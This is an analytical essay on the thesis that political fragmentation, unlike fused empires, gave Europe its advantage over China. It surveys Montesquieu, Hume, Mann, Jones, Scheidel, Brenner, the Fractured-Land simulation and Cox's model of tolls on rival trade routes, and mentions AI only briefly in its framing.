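# Fragmented Power, Fused Empires and AI: Does Political Division Still Bring a Competitive Advantage?

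## What are fragmented and fused power, and what advantage is claimed?

Between about 1500 and 1900, a few countries in northwestern Europe grew richer than the great empires of Asia and became strong enough to defeat them. China had been well ahead of Europe in the eleventh century, and historians have attributed the reversal to coal, colonies, science, religion and luck. One long-standing explanation is that power in Europe was divided. After the western half of the Roman Empire collapsed in the fifth century, no ruler again controlled most of Europe, and inside most European kingdoms the ruler had to deal with churches, nobles, cities and merchants who had power of their own. People who favour this explanation think that this division left Europeans freer to try new things and quicker to drop what failed. The best-known modern versions are in *The European Miracle* (1981) by the economic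 historian Eric Jones, *The Sources of Social Power* (1986) by the sociologist Michael Mann, and *Escape from Rome* (2019) by the ancient historian Walter Scheidel. If this explanation is right, modern one-party states may have the same handicap as the old empires, and advanced AI might or might not remove it.

### Four sources of power

Mann sorts power into four kinds, each with its own organizations. *Sources of power*, a set of University of Sussex teaching notes on Mann, describes ideological power as the social organization of knowledge and meaning, and economic power as the organization of how people extract, transform, distribute and consume the things they live on. The medieval Catholic Church had a great deal of ideological power, and a modern corporation has economic power. Mann defines military power, such as an army's, as "the social organization of concentrated lethal violence".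 He defines political power as the centralized regulation of life within a territory. Only states have political power in this sense, and they exercise it through law courts, councils and ministries.

Mann counts four kinds of power, while most social theorists count three because they treat armies as part of the state. He separates military power because many armed forces have not belonged to a state, including feudal levies, orders of knights, guerrillas, and the private army of the British East India Company, a trading firm. Armies can also conquer new territory, which ministries can't do because they only administer what their state already holds.

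In a fused regime, one organization controls all or nearly all of the four sources. The Communist Party of the Soviet Union came close to controlling all four. Its members ran the ministries and the planning offices that directed the factories, its political officers watched the army, and its censors decided what people could print. A king of France around 1200 had far less control. The pope could excommunicate him, his barons had their own knights, and guilds and towns ran much of the trade. Mann calls a shared culture with many independent holders of power a multi-power-actor civilization. He contrasts it with the empire of domination, a large empire held together chiefly by conquest and compulsion.

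Fusion comes in degrees, and a ruler's right to command is a poor measure of it. Schroeder's *Introduction* to a volume of essays on Mann explains Mann's distinction between despotic power, which is power over society, and infrastructural power, which is the ability to reach into society and get decisions carried out. Premodern emperors had much of the first and little of the second. Feudal kings had little of either, while Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union had both. An emperor who could have any minister killed might still not have known what was happening in most villages. Imperial China was therefore more loosely fused than a twentieth-century party state, and the penalties of fusion need not be the same in both.

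### Division between states and division within them

Fragmentation between states means that a region contains several independent states and none can rule the rest. Scheidel measures it by the share of the population that one power rules. Rome ruled more than 80 percent of Europe's people, and no later power ruled more than about 20 percent. Fragmentation within a state means that bodies such as churches, cities, parliaments and firms hold power that the ruler cannot simply command. Scheidel includes both kinds, and calls the combination polycentrism when it lasts.

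For centuries Europe had both division between states and independent power within them, which makes it hard to tell which mattered. But a region can have the first without the second. Eighteenth-century Prussia and Sweden belonged to a thoroughly divided system of states, yet historians describe both as garrison states, in which the ruler organized much of society around the needs of the army. The economist Mark Koyama (2021) reports in *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions*, a long review of Scheidel's book, that settled farming societies normally kept less than 1 percent of their people under arms. Prussia kept 4 percent in 1750, and Sweden kept 8.5 percent in 1707, an army of 120,000 out of a population of 1.4 million. A region made up entirely of such states would be politically divided but have little independent power within any state, although neither Prussia nor Sweden was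 a fused regime in the Soviet sense.

The United States is the reverse case, a very large federation with much internal division. In *How the Fall of Empire Spurred the Rise of Modernity*, the historian of education David Labaree (2025) compares its universities with Europe as Scheidel describes it. American colleges grew up without a strong central state or a dominant church to direct them. They had to compete for students and money even though they were in the same country, and they ended up leading the academic world.

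### From Montesquieu and Hume to the present

Koyama traces this line of thought to two eighteenth-century writers, Montesquieu and David Hume. In *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), Montesquieu argued that Asia's wide plains produced vast empires that only a despot could hold together, while Europe's mountains and seas produced states of moderate size. A ruler could govern these smaller states by law, and had good reason to, because a lawless state would decay and its neighbours would conquer it. This argument already contains the idea that rivals punish bad government. Montesquieu also made claims that no modern author would defend, including that hot climates make people servile. Céline Spector, a scholar of Montesquieu, asks whether his Asia was a myth that flattered Europe. That worry persists, and it is one reason the modern debate depends so heavily on actual Chinese data.

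Hume's essay *Of the Rise and Progress of the Arts and Sciences* (1742) is more concerned with ideas than with armies. He thought that nothing favoured learning more than "a number of neighbouring and independent states, connected together by commerce and policy". Such neighbours try to outdo each other, but Hume put more weight on how small territories limit both power and authority. Power is easier to resist in a small state because everyone soon hears of an act of oppression. By authority he meant people's deference to a famous teacher. In China, he wrote, the authority of Confucius spread easily from one corner of the empire to the other, and nobody had the courage to dispute it. In Europe a doctrine had to withstand criticism from foreigners who felt no loyalty to its author. The French strongly favoured Descartes's philosophy until other nations found its weak points, and Newton's severest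 critics were foreigners.

Hume's argument applies only to independent states that trade and communicate with each other. He also believed that the sciences could first grow only under a free government, but that people could afterwards transplant them into any other kind, including a despotism.

Koyama's list of later contributors includes the historians Henri Pirenne and Paul Kennedy, the economist John Hicks, Jones, the geographer Jared Diamond and the economic historian Joel Mokyr. They disagree about a lot and do not all defend the same proposition.

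### The thesis as a chain of claims

Heller, in *Systemic Inter-State Fragmentation Enabled the European Miracle*, quotes Scheidel's compact version of the argument: "fragmentation generated diversity, competition, and innovation", while the stability of the state system preserved what worked best, "rewarding winners and punishing losers". This contains several distinct causal claims.

1. Political division caused people to produce and adopt more new ideas.
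2. Political division caused rulers and societies to notice and correct their mistakes faster.
3. More innovation and faster correction made the divided region richer and stronger in war.
4. Rivals then used that wealth and strength against slower regimes, which had to reform or lose.

A regime that produces too few new ideas suffers an innovation penalty, and one that is slow to correct its mistakes suffers an adaptation penalty. Someone could accept one of these claims and reject another.

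A secure, united empire that invented as much as Europe did, over several centuries, would refute the claim that innovation needed division. China under the Northern Song dynasty (960–1127) is the obvious candidate. Broadberry and Zhai (2025), in *Innovation and the Great Divergence*, estimate China's total factor productivity, which is the part of output that growth in labour, land, capital and education cannot account for. They find that it rose under the Northern Song, when China was the world's richest country, and mostly fell under the Ming and Qing dynasties. The rise under the Northern Song was too brief to refute the claim, especially as the Song emperors had powerful rival states on their northern frontier. Geography could also refute the claim. If Europe's long coastline both kept the continent divided and made trade cheap, the coastline might have been the real source of Europe's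 advantage, and division only a by-product.

The claim that divided power corrects mistakes faster is harder to test, because a historian would need a list of mistakes and a date by which each ruler could have known better. The claim fails if kings with rivals kept ruinous policies about as long as emperors did. Hume's example of Descartes is good, but it concerns a theory of physics, not a ruler's policy. War was the harshest check on a European king's policies, but going to war was quite often the mistake that needed correcting.

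The claim that innovation and correction made Europe rich and strong would fail if its wealth came from sources that owed little to either. Revisionist historians such as Kenneth Pomeranz have argued roughly this, pointing to Britain's convenient coal and its American colonies. Mann answers that Europeans won those colonies with firepower they had developed by fighting each other, which would make the colonies a result of Europe's division rather than a separate explanation for its wealth.

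Mann's own wording points to a weakness in the claim that war punished slow regimes. He describes a process in which "bigger or better-organized" states swallowed the small ones, but size and organization are different advantages. If the winners were mostly bigger, then war favored states with more people and territory, and a slow regime could survive on size alone. Sweden mobilized a larger share of its people than any other state in Koyama's comparison, including the Roman Republic, yet its military power collapsed in the eighteenth century. Frequent cases of large, backward states losing to more adaptable states no bigger than themselves would better support the claim.

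Scheidel calls the absence of empire an indispensable precondition of Europe's rise, which means that the rise could not have happened under an empire. A divided region that stayed poor doesn't refute this, because a precondition doesn't guarantee the result. Only an empire that made the breakthrough, or plainly would have, could refute it. The stronger claim that division reliably produces progress is much easier to challenge, but anyone predicting that today's fused regimes will fall behind needs it.

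### An advantage for whom?

In *The absence of the Roman Empire fueled Western civilization, Stanford scholar says*, a Stanford News interview about the book, Scheidel grants that empires provided peace and stability and that Europe's violent competition caused suffering. Many of the competing states did not survive. Burgundy, for example, had one of the most splendid courts of the fifteenth century, but its duke died at the battle of Nancy in 1477 and the French crown soon took the duchy. In a preface written in 2012, Mann conceded that his book had rather neglected how war wiped out many of Europe's states.

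An advantage for a system of states is different from an advantage for each state in it. The system gains if the best technique or institution in the region keeps improving and others can copy it. A state gains only if it does better than it would have as a province of an empire, which is doubtful for a state on the losing side. Similarly, an industry can make rapid progress while most of its firms go bankrupt.

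The income figures fit this picture. According to Broadberry and Zhai, Italy and Spain were richer than Britain and the Netherlands before the Black Death of the mid-fourteenth century. The Dutch overtook Italy in the sixteenth century, and Britain took the lead later. Outside the northwest, Europe had no upward trend in income per head between 1300 and 1800, even though countries such as Poland, Portugal and Germany were part of the same divided continent. The figures could show competition between states working, with the lead passing to whichever country was doing best, but they could equally show that division was not enough and that the northwest had some further advantage.

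Europe's rulers did not want the competition to continue either. The Habsburgs, Louis XIV and Napoleon all tried to end it by winning, and alliances of other states stopped them. People outside Europe had even less reason to welcome it. Mann thinks that native peoples across much of the world would have been better off without the British Empire. In this debate, "advantage" means wealth and power relative to others, whether or not the result was good.

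### When did Europe pull ahead?

In what historians call the Great Divergence, northwestern Europe became much richer and stronger than China and other regions. Scheidel places a "First Great Divergence" long before it, centred on the sixth century, when the Sui dynasty reunified China and nobody managed to reunify Europe. That earlier split concerned the shape of states, not living standards.

Historians disagree about when the economic divergence began. For much of the twentieth century they thought that Europe had been drawing ahead since 1500 or even 1300. Around 2000, Pomeranz and others, known as the California School, argued that the Yangzi Delta, the richest part of China, was as developed as Britain or the Netherlands as late as 1800. Economic historians have since used tax rolls, customs accounts and local gazetteers to rebuild national income estimates for both ends of Eurasia.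 Using these estimates, Broadberry, Guan and Li, in *China, Europe, and the Great Divergence*, date the start to around 1700. In Broadberry and Zhai's newer series, the Dutch moved ahead of the Delta for a time in the early seventeenth century and the Delta then nearly caught up, but from about 1700 Britain rose while the Delta began a long decline. Pomeranz now also accepts an eighteenth-century date.

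In *Dating the Great Divergence*, Goldstone (2021) uses much the same European figures but still dates the divergence to 1800. English income per head rose by 135 percent between 1270 and 1750, but nearly all of the rise came in 1350–1400 and 1650–1700, both times while the population was falling. Without those periods, the gain over almost five hundred years is 12.4 percent. Holland was barely 4 percent richer per head in the first years of the nineteenth century than in the 1590s. For Goldstone, the divergence begins only when income per head keeps rising while the population grows, and passes the highest levels any earlier society had reached. Broadberry and his colleagues date it to when the richest region of Europe pulled ahead of the richest region of China. Both can be right, since much of the disagreement is about which event to call the divergence.

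Broadberry and Zhai report that northwestern Europe pulled ahead because its bad periods became rarer and milder, a change they trace to the years after the Black Death. Its growth in good periods was, if anything, slowing. This is roughly what one would expect if Europe's advantage lay more in recovering from setbacks than in invention, although better harvests or safer trade could produce the same pattern.

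Whichever date one prefers, Europe had been divided for more than a thousand years before it was clearly richer than China. A reviewer of Scheidel in the magazine Reason asks why, if polycentrism is the key to innovation, it took so long. A precondition can exist that long before it has an effect, but then something else has to explain the timing. Anyone who believes that division drives progress by itself has to explain the delay.

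## How do Mann, Jones and Scheidel explain Europe's lead over the empires?

Mann, Jones and Scheidel each have to explain why Europe's lead over China came a thousand years after the fall of Rome. Mann thinks Europe was already changing fast by 1150, but mostly in farming, which outsiders had no reason to look at. Jones thinks Europeans grew richer slowly, because they lost less of what they produced to disasters and to their rulers. Scheidel thinks division helped Europe only because it lasted, and that for centuries most European states were too weak to compete seriously.

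### Mann's headless federation

In *European conclusions*, a chapter of his 1986 book, Mann describes mid-twelfth-century Europe as an "acephalous federation", or a headless one. It consisted of villages, manors and small states, and no king, pope or emperor could direct more than part of it. Mann considers it the most inventive farming civilization since the Iron Age began. Peasants and lords were adopting the heavy plough, which could turn wet northern soils, along with the watermill, the horse collar and a crop rotation that rested a third of the land each year instead of half.

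Mann distinguishes intensive power, the ability to get a high level of effort from an organization's members, from extensive power, the ability to organize many people over great distances. Europe's manors had a lot of intensive power, but its kings had little extensive power, so the rest of the world hardly noticed Europe.

Without a central ruler, Europe might easily have been too dangerous for trade. Mann argues that the Catholic Church reduced this danger by giving Europeans shared rules of conduct, which they partly obeyed even where no state could enforce them. He calls this normative pacification. A Genoese merchant and a Flemish cloth-maker had no ruler or law court in common, but both belonged to Christendom and feared excommunication, so they had some grounds for trusting each other. Villages and lords also had some security in their property. Since no distant ruler could take the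 whole surplus, people who improved their land kept much of the gain. It is hard to measure how much the Church reduced violence. From the late tenth century, its councils repeatedly forbade knights to attack peasants, clergy and merchants, which is evidence that the bishops wanted peace but also that the attacks continued.

In his chapter on the years 1155–1477, Mann dates the start of the federation's long collapse to the late twelfth century. He thinks three larger networks then harnessed the villages' early dynamism, and that these networks, rather than the federation itself, made Europe powerful abroad. Capitalism linked private owners and workers through markets across the continent. What he calls the organic state brought the leading classes into government, as when English landowners and merchants voted taxes in Parliament. The states also formed a civilization of rivals that fought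 constantly but recognized one another, exchanged ambassadors and signed treaties. By 1815 a few national states and their colonies had replaced the patchwork of manors.

Power inside each state therefore became less fragmented during the centuries in which Europe grew strong, so Mann's account does not support the idea that more division is always better. In his account, local freedom under shared rules came first, and stronger states later built on it.

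Mann opens his chapter on the period before 1155 by conceding that nobody can study medieval Europe without thinking of the industrial capitalism that came afterwards. He accepts this "teleological bias" as justified. The risk is that a historian who knows the outcome will notice Europe's ploughs and watermills but overlook equally promising developments elsewhere, such as the ironworks of Song China, because they led to nothing comparable.

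### What empires did well

Mann's chapter *The first empires of domination* deals with conquerors such as Sargon of Akkad, who united the cities of Mesopotamia around 2300 BCE. Its theme is "compulsory cooperation", a phrase he takes from the Victorian sociologist Herbert Spencer. Mann thinks conquest could make a region richer as well as hold its people back. Soldiers made the roads safer, and the army gave producers a large and steady customer for food, metal and cloth. Rulers imposed common weights, measures and later coins, and they made people work harder than they would have chosen to. Conquerors also moved craftsmen and techniques from one province to another.

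These gains tended to undermine the empire that produced them. Landowners, traders and preachers used the same roads and coins as the army and built up power of their own. Christianity spread through the Roman Empire in this way. Hall and Schroeder's *An Anatomy of Power* explains that in Mann's theory, relations between states alternate between hegemonic empires and multi-state civilizations.

If Mann is right, the innovation penalty varies among fused regimes. Where roads are dangerous and every town has its own measures, a conqueror may introduce safe roads and common measures that quarrelling cities would not have managed. The penalty presumably grows once these exist and further progress depends on ideas that nobody at court has had.

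### Brenner's objection

The Marxist historian Robert Brenner doubts that Mann's history follows from his theory. In *From theory to history*, Brenner (2009) points out that Mann insists societies are never single systems but overlapping networks, with no overall structure constraining the people in them. If so, there is no reason to expect a whole civilization to develop in one direction, yet Mann writes about "the European dynamic" as if Europe had.

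Brenner's own explanation, first set out in the 1970s, concerns who controlled the land and on what terms. Feudal peasants held plots that fed them, and lords took a share by force. Neither had to cut costs to survive, and a lord who wanted more found it easier to take it from his peasants or seize a neighbour's estate than to improve his farming. This arrangement broke down differently in England, where peasants won their personal freedom after the Black Death but lords kept most of the land and increasingly leased it at market rents. A tenant who farmed badly could not pay and lost the farm, so tenants had to specialize and improve. French peasants kept a secure hold on their plots and went on dividing them among their children. East of the Elbe, lords forced peasants back into serfdom.

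England, France and Poland all belonged to the same divided continent, so this comparison counts against the view that division alone explains Europe's lead. Poland is the hardest case for that view. Its nobles elected the king and could block his laws, so the ruler faced about as much independent power as any in Europe, and the nobles used their freedom to tie peasants to the soil. Turchin (2020), a scholar who builds mathematical models of history, adds in *The Great Escape*, a review of Scheidel, that Poland-Lithuania lost its capacity for internal cooperation and that its neighbours partitioned it in the eighteenth century.

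Brenner's argument also fits the income estimates, in which only the northwest pulls ahead. It explains the Dutch less fully, since many Dutch farmers owned their land and still became thoroughly commercial. Brenner and Mann disagree only about what made Europe grow. English leases could have driven growth, as Brenner argues, even if an emperor in Paris or Vienna would have prevented them.

### Jones and the states system

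Jones begins *The European Miracle* by arguing that floods, earthquakes and droughts destroyed more of what people had built in Asia than in Europe. Europe's worst disasters were epidemics, which killed people but left fields, mills and houses to the survivors. Europeans also married later and had fewer children than they could have had, which left more income per person.

Trade came next, as Europe's varied soils and climates gave each region something ordinary to sell, such as grain, salt, timber, wine or wool. A ruler can easily seize a chest of jewels, but he has little use for a confiscated barge of salt and does better by letting the salt trade continue and taxing it.

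But Jones put great weight on the states system. Europe's best farmland lay in scattered patches such as the Paris basin and the Po valley, with mountains, marshes and forests between them. Each patch could support a state strong enough to defend itself but not to conquer all the others. Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues (2020), in *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis*, quote his remark that natural barriers "helped to hold the ring" between Europe's peoples. Rivals of moderate size limited arbitrary rule, since a king who plundered his merchants made his neighbours richer. The damage from one government's blunder also tended to stop at its border, which helped protect the system as a whole.

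Jones thought that Europe's separate states avoided cultural isolation and stagnation because their educated people shared a religion and a learned language, Latin, and because craftsmen moved about, so a technique from one state soon reached the rest. Europeans got some of the benefits of a very large society without a single ruler.

Jones saw the Ottoman, Mughal and Manchu empires as conquest regimes that took revenue from the peasants and gave little back. European governments, by contrast, gradually took on useful jobs, including quarantine against plague and famine relief. He therefore credited states with helping actively as well as with not interfering.

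Jones wrote that China had come very close to industrializing in the fourteenth century, which suggests that an empire could have done it. In *Growth Recurring* (1988), he argued that income per head had also risen in Song China and in Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, so the puzzle was why such growth usually stopped. A large part of his answer was that rulers and elites found it easier to take wealth than to let others create it. This later argument makes Europe less exceptional, but divided power still has a role in protecting wealth from rulers and elites.

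Later scholars have most questioned the last step, from politics to machines. Jones called the European states system "as crucial to understanding long-run economic development" as to explaining the industrial world of the nineteenth century. In the extracts that Heller reproduces, Scheidel pairs this claim with a challenge from the economic historian Peer Vries, who says believers in the states system must explain "how exactly to connect political power and steam power". Most of the advantages Jones lists, such as late marriage, fewer floods and safe trade, could explain a prosperous farming society with good markets, but not a steam engine that pumps water out of a coal mine.

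### Scheidel's argument from the missing empire

Scheidel takes the four sources of power from Mann and much of his account of competition from the tradition Jones belongs to. He adds a systematic comparison with regions where empires returned. After Rome, no power ruled more than about a fifth of Europe's population, and the maximum share was similarly low within the old Roman borders. In the Middle East, India and China, regions that had once supported a huge empire usually got another. Scheidel concludes that the puzzle is why nothing like the Roman Empire returned to Europe. He thinks its fall needs no special explanation, because all such empires fall unless they turn into nation-states.

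Scheidel treats Rome as the oddity. It grew up on the edge of the ancient world's system of great powers, which left it alone for a long time. It turned defeated Italians into allies and citizens, so it could replace lost armies when its enemies could not. Koyama reports Scheidel's count that the Romans were at war in 291 of the 310 years from 410 to 101 BCE. They also gained control of the entire Mediterranean coast, which nobody has done since. Scheidel thinks an invasion by Alexander the Great might have stopped them in the late fourth century BCE, but that by Hannibal's time it was almost certainly too late to stop them.

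Scheidel then looks for later moments when a comparable empire might have formed. He holds that a fair counterfactual changes as little as possible, so a historian may reverse the result of a battle but not give a whole continent a new tax system. He examines seven junctures, with the Second World War as an afterthought, and finds that no small change at any of them would have been enough to produce such an empire.

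| Period | Possible empire | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Sixth century | The eastern Roman Empire under Justinian | Plague, invasions and too few soldiers |
| Seventh and eighth centuries | The Arab caliphate | Feuds among the conquerors and weak central control of distant provinces |
| Around 800 | Charlemagne's Franks | Strong landed lords, little taxation and partition among heirs |
| Tenth to thirteenth centuries | The German emperors | Independent nobles, popes and Italian cities |
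| Mid-thirteenth century | The Mongols | Too little pasture in western Europe for about ten horses per man |
| Sixteenth century | The Habsburgs or the Ottomans | Each other, France and the German Protestant princes |
| Late seventeenth century to 1815 | France, from Louis XIV to Napoleon | Alliances of the other powers |

Most of these verdicts are plausible individually, but the method is loose because the historian decides what counts as a "small change". Turchin thinks counterfactuals are worth doing only with an explicit mathematical model. Koyama points out that Scheidel applies the test rigorously to Europe, but nobody has yet asked with the same care whether small changes could have kept China divided. If they could have, the contrast between Europe and China would owe more to luck than Scheidel allows.

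### The First Great Divergence

Scheidel attributes the contrast partly to taxation. After the Han dynasty collapsed, new rulers in China rebuilt a land tax that paid for a central army, and the Sui used such resources to reunify the country. In western Europe, the Germanic kings settled their warriors on land, and the Roman tax system slowly decayed. A lord who lived off his own estate did not need the king's pay, so he had less reason to obey the king.

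The four sources of power then separated, or became "unbundled" in Scheidel's word. Kings claimed political power, lords and knights held most military power, the Church held ideological power, and lords contested economic power with merchants and townsmen. Nobody could do much without the others' cooperation, so they bargained, and this bargaining produced estates, parliaments and self-governing towns.

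Koyama cites some evidence that this made rulers more secure. The political scientist Lisa Blaydes and the economist Eric Chaney found that from the ninth century European rulers began to stay in power longer than Middle Eastern rulers. But long reigns are poor evidence of shared power. Chinese emperors, who had no parliaments, also became more secure at about the same time, apparently because polygamy gave them a reliable supply of heirs.

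The next step of the argument depends on independent power within each state, because competition between states might otherwise have militarized all of them. During China's Warring States period, from 475 to 221 BCE, rival kings conscripted their peasants and centralized their governments until one of them, the king of Qin, conquered the rest. In the passages that Heller reproduces, Scheidel says that Europe generally avoided this because its kings faced organized power inside their own realms. Later kings did regain control of the armies and bring the churches under their authority, but by then there were so many states that they did it in different ways and to different degrees. When a method worked in one state, the others came under pressure to copy it.

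The ruler of a whole region has different incentives. He already holds nearly everything worth conquering, so better taxation or a better army would gain him little. His remaining enemies are often nomads, and a larger infantry is not much use against horsemen who can ride away. He mainly wants to keep the provinces together, and the easiest way is to leave local elites alone and discourage disruption. Such a state could keep the peace, and Scheidel grants that markets and specialization made its people richer up to a point. He deliberately simplifies this picture. Song China is consistent with his reasoning because it faced strong rivals and its government did work to strengthen itself.

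This also partly answers the question about timing. In Scheidel's view, even an empire that returns only every few centuries does harm, because it interrupts whatever began during the period of division. Division also does little good while states are as weak as most of those in medieval Europe, which fought only small wars. On this account, competition became productive only when population, trade and taxation had recovered enough for kings to fight sustained wars.

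### Does every explanation need the absence of empire?

Scheidel also makes a bolder claim. Scholars have credited the Great Divergence to institutions, colonies, protectionism, science, bourgeois values and continual war, and he argues that all of these explanations depend on the absence of a Roman-style empire, so his claim would hold whichever of them is right.

European rulers sent ships across the oceans to seek colonies because their rivals might get there first, and they drew on the seamanship of independent trading cities such as Genoa. A Roman emperor with no rival would have had much less reason to do this, and a Ming emperor, who did send out great fleets, was free to stop. Scheidel uses the Byzantine Empire as his model for the institutions of a surviving Rome. Koyama reports that its rulers regulated the economy and managed the church, and that it never adopted the communes,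 guilds, public debt or parliaments of the medieval West.

Scheidel's argument has the same form each time. Some factor, such as colonies, was needed for industrialization, and an empire would have prevented it, so industrialization needed the absence of empire. The premise about empire is nearly true by definition for parliaments and free cities, which are forms of divided power. It is much weaker for coal, which Britain would have had whoever ruled it, and for the Black Death, which would have killed people under an empire too. Scheidel extends his claim even to explanations based on population and wages. He could correctly say that scarce workers get higher pay only if their masters can't force them to stay, but the lords of eastern Europe forced workers to stay without an empire.

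Portugal, Poland and Britain had the absence of empire in common for thirteen centuries. So even if Scheidel is right about every factor, that absence can't explain why the steam engine came into use in Britain and not the other two, or in the eighteenth century and not the thirteenth. He accepts this, and says that even western Europe is too broad a unit. He quotes the economic historian Robert Allen's view that the only route to the twentieth century "traversed northern Britain".

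A condition can be necessary without explaining much. Industrial Britain also needed iron ore and a supply of food, and nobody thinks that either explains the Industrial Revolution. To show that division mattered more than these, one would have to show that it greatly raised the odds of industrialization. There is some evidence that division helped elsewhere, since Turchin lists classical Greece, medieval northern Italy and Warring States China as divided and unusually inventive. But he also names southern India and Southeast Asia as regions where, as in western Europe, large empires did not keep returning, and neither industrialized first. Koyama, who largely agrees with Scheidel, admits that we do not yet know "how much it mattered". This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to apply the theory to modern states, because they cannot base a forecast on a precondition whose importance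 is unknown.

### Why did Europe stay divided?

The geographer Jared Diamond gave the best-known answer in 1997. He argued that mountains, forests and a jagged coastline broke Europe into natural units, while China had two great river valleys that were easy to join. Critics soon replied that China is more mountainous than Europe. About 33 percent of China's traditional farming heartland lies above 1,000 metres, compared with about 6 percent of Europe.

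In the published version of *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (2023), Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues tested the idea with a simulation. They divided the world's land into 65,641 hexagons, each about a day's walk from centre to edge, and recorded how rugged, hot, cold and fertile each one was. Every hexagon starts as an independent state in 1000 BCE, and the simulation runs for 500 five-year rounds, up to 1500 CE.

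In each round a hexagon may come into conflict with a neighbour, and fertile land attracts more conflict. If different states own the two hexagons, they go to war, and the chance that state A takes the disputed hexagon from state B is

A's total resources ÷ (A's resources + B's resources) × 1 ÷ (1 + obstacle score).

The obstacle score is that of the more difficult of the two hexagons. On easy ground the score is zero, so one state always wins, and two equal states have an even chance. In terrain more rugged than 90 percent of hexagons, the score is about 2, so two equal states each win one war in six, and two wars in three end without conquest. Wars across water are rarer, and a state can use only a third of its overseas resources in a war. Border hexagons sometimes break away, most often from large states with long frontiers in difficult terrain.

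Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues measured unification by squaring each state's share of a region's hexagons and adding the squares. A single state scores 1, and five equal states score 0.2. Over 30 runs, China passed 0.5 after about 300 rounds and approached 1 by the end, while Europe was still at about 0.2. Europe ended up with several medium-sized states of similar strength, roughly as it had in 1500, rather than many tiny ones.

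They then removed parts of the geography to see which mattered. When they made all land equally fertile but kept the mountains and seas, the results hardly changed. When they removed the obstacles but kept the real differences in fertility, China still unified first, and Europe followed a few centuries later when a power from the east conquered the west. The two regions unified at the same pace only when both the obstacles and the differences in fertility were removed. In the model, either broken terrain or scattered farmland is therefore enough to slow Europe's unification. China's large, flat and fertile northern plain helped empire-builders because whoever won it had more resources than any remaining rival, and most of the mountains lay outside it.

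The simulation is impressive for so few assumptions, but its states never plan or form alliances. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues expect that alliances would strengthen their result, because Europe's medium-sized states could combine against a conqueror, whereas weaker Chinese states had little hope once a rival held the northern plain. The basic model does not produce an empire like the Mongols', and one like Rome's seems to require special luck. China's history was also messier than the average simulation run, with the country united for only 1,142 of the 2,132 years between 221 BCE and 1911.

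Turchin rejects the argument from terrain entirely. He says that seas connected Europeans more often than they separated them, that Rome fed itself with grain shipped from Africa, and that the land from France to Russia is flat. Russians and Germans have taken Paris, and Poles and Frenchmen have taken Moscow, yet none of those conquests lasted. He also found that only one of the 49 unifications of China in the simulation's 2020 version began near Xi'an in the northwest, although that was historically the most common starting point. The 2023 version partly corrects this. When Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues add the steppe and the easily worked soils of the upper Yellow River, some unifications start on the plain around Xi'an.

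Turchin argues that mounted archers from the steppe pushed nearby farming societies to form large states for defence. Scheidel agrees that distance from the steppe probably mattered more than mountains or coasts.

None of this work shows that division made Europe rich. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues said in 2020 that a reader can accept their account of why Europe was divided without believing that division caused the Great Divergence.

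### Where the three disagree

Mann's explanation depends on Christendom more than the others do. In his account, the European federation would have had no peace and little trade without it, and the early growth in farming would have been much less likely to spread. Jones needs a common culture too, but mainly as a channel for techniques and ideas, so trade and travel might have served instead. Scheidel, in *Excerpts from Escape from Rome*, describes the Enlightenment as the product of political splintering and "overarching cultural integration", but he suspects that competition mattered more than unity and says that whether competition alone would have been enough is unanswerable. The Reformation offers a rough test, because it split Christendom in the sixteenth century and the northwest pulled ahead afterwards. This is no great problem for Mann, in whose account markets, states and diplomacy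 had by then taken over much of the Church's role. But it suggests that by 1700 Europeans needed to share much less culture than a common church.

Jones and Scheidel both think that Europe's physical geography favoured several states over one. Scheidel adds the influence of the steppe, but insists that geography only changed the odds. Jones also gives nature a direct economic role, through disasters and the range of goods that each region could sell. This makes his theory richer but harder to test, since the same coastline could both keep states apart and make trade cheap. Mann considers soils and seas too, but he relies much more on the particular organizations that existed at a particular time, so he has less reason to expect the same result in another region with similar terrain.

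The disagreement about states matters most for judging modern regimes. In Mann's account, growth starts where states are almost absent, and states become important later, chiefly through war. Jones wants governments that rivals can restrain but that can still run a quarantine. In his account, even a ruler with great power at home would have to worry about neighbours, so foreign competition might provide much of the restraint. Scheidel's comparison with China's Warring States suggests that this is optimistic. Their kings faced dangerous neighbours for more than two centuries and responded by concentrating power, until a single emperor held all of it.

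## How did the chance to leave restrain rulers and protect new ideas?

Jones argued that a European king who plundered his merchants made his neighbours richer. His argument relies on exit, the ability of people, money, goods or ideas to move out of a ruler's reach. Exit can restrain a ruler even when nobody leaves, because a king who expects high tolls to drive merchants to another road has a reason to keep them low. But this works only if there is somewhere else to go and the ruler minds the loss. Kings usually minded losing trade, since they lived partly off taxes on it.

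### Tolls on rival routes

The political scientist Gary Cox turned this argument into a simple model. Merchants can send goods between two cities by several routes. Each route has a cost of carriage, a toll, and a risk that the ruler will demand an arbitrary surcharge on the way. Merchants choose the route with the lowest total. A ruler who controls all the routes charges whatever toll brings in the most money. If a rival controls the next-best route, the ruler can charge no more than the difference in cost between the two routes.

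Suppose transporting goods costs 10 percent of their price through Ruler A's land and 13 percent through Ruler B's. Suppose also that a single ruler of both lands would charge a toll of 20 percent. If A and B are rivals, B will cut his toll to almost nothing rather than get no traffic. Merchants can then use B's road for about 13 percent, so A can charge a toll of only about 3 percent.

So far, the risk of surcharges has been the same on both roads, so it has not affected which one merchants choose. Suppose they consider the risk as bad as paying another 2 percent, and B accepts a parliament that can block surcharges. B's road still costs 13 percent, but A's now costs 10 percent for carriage and 2 percent for the risk, plus the toll. To keep his traffic, A has to lower his toll to 1 percent, so merchants on his road benefit from a parliament in another country. If the risk were as bad as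 paying another 4 percent, A would lose the traffic even with no toll, unless he too accepted a similar limit on his power.

Real rulers could avoid some of this competition. Two neighbours might agree to keep their tolls high, or A might send soldiers to close B's road. If B's road cost 35 percent, A could charge the full 20 percent and still keep the traffic. Political division therefore helps merchants most where several routes cost about the same. Cox thinks Europe's coasts, which had many good harbours, offered such routes.

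His main historical example is the Champagne fairs, which in the thirteenth century were Europe's leading market for textiles, furs, leather and spices. Italian merchants reached them over the Alps. Late in the century, the counts of Savoy tightened their control of the Alpine passes, the king of France annexed Champagne, and both raised their charges. The Venetians and Genoese responded by improving their galleys until they could sail to Bruges. The count of Savoy lowered his tolls in 1295 and 1300 to win the Italians back, but the sea route kept getting safer and faster, and by 1350 the fairs had practically ended. Tolls may not have been the only reason for the fairs' decline, since France also went to war with Flanders in 1297, but the count's reductions are good evidence that he thought he was competing.

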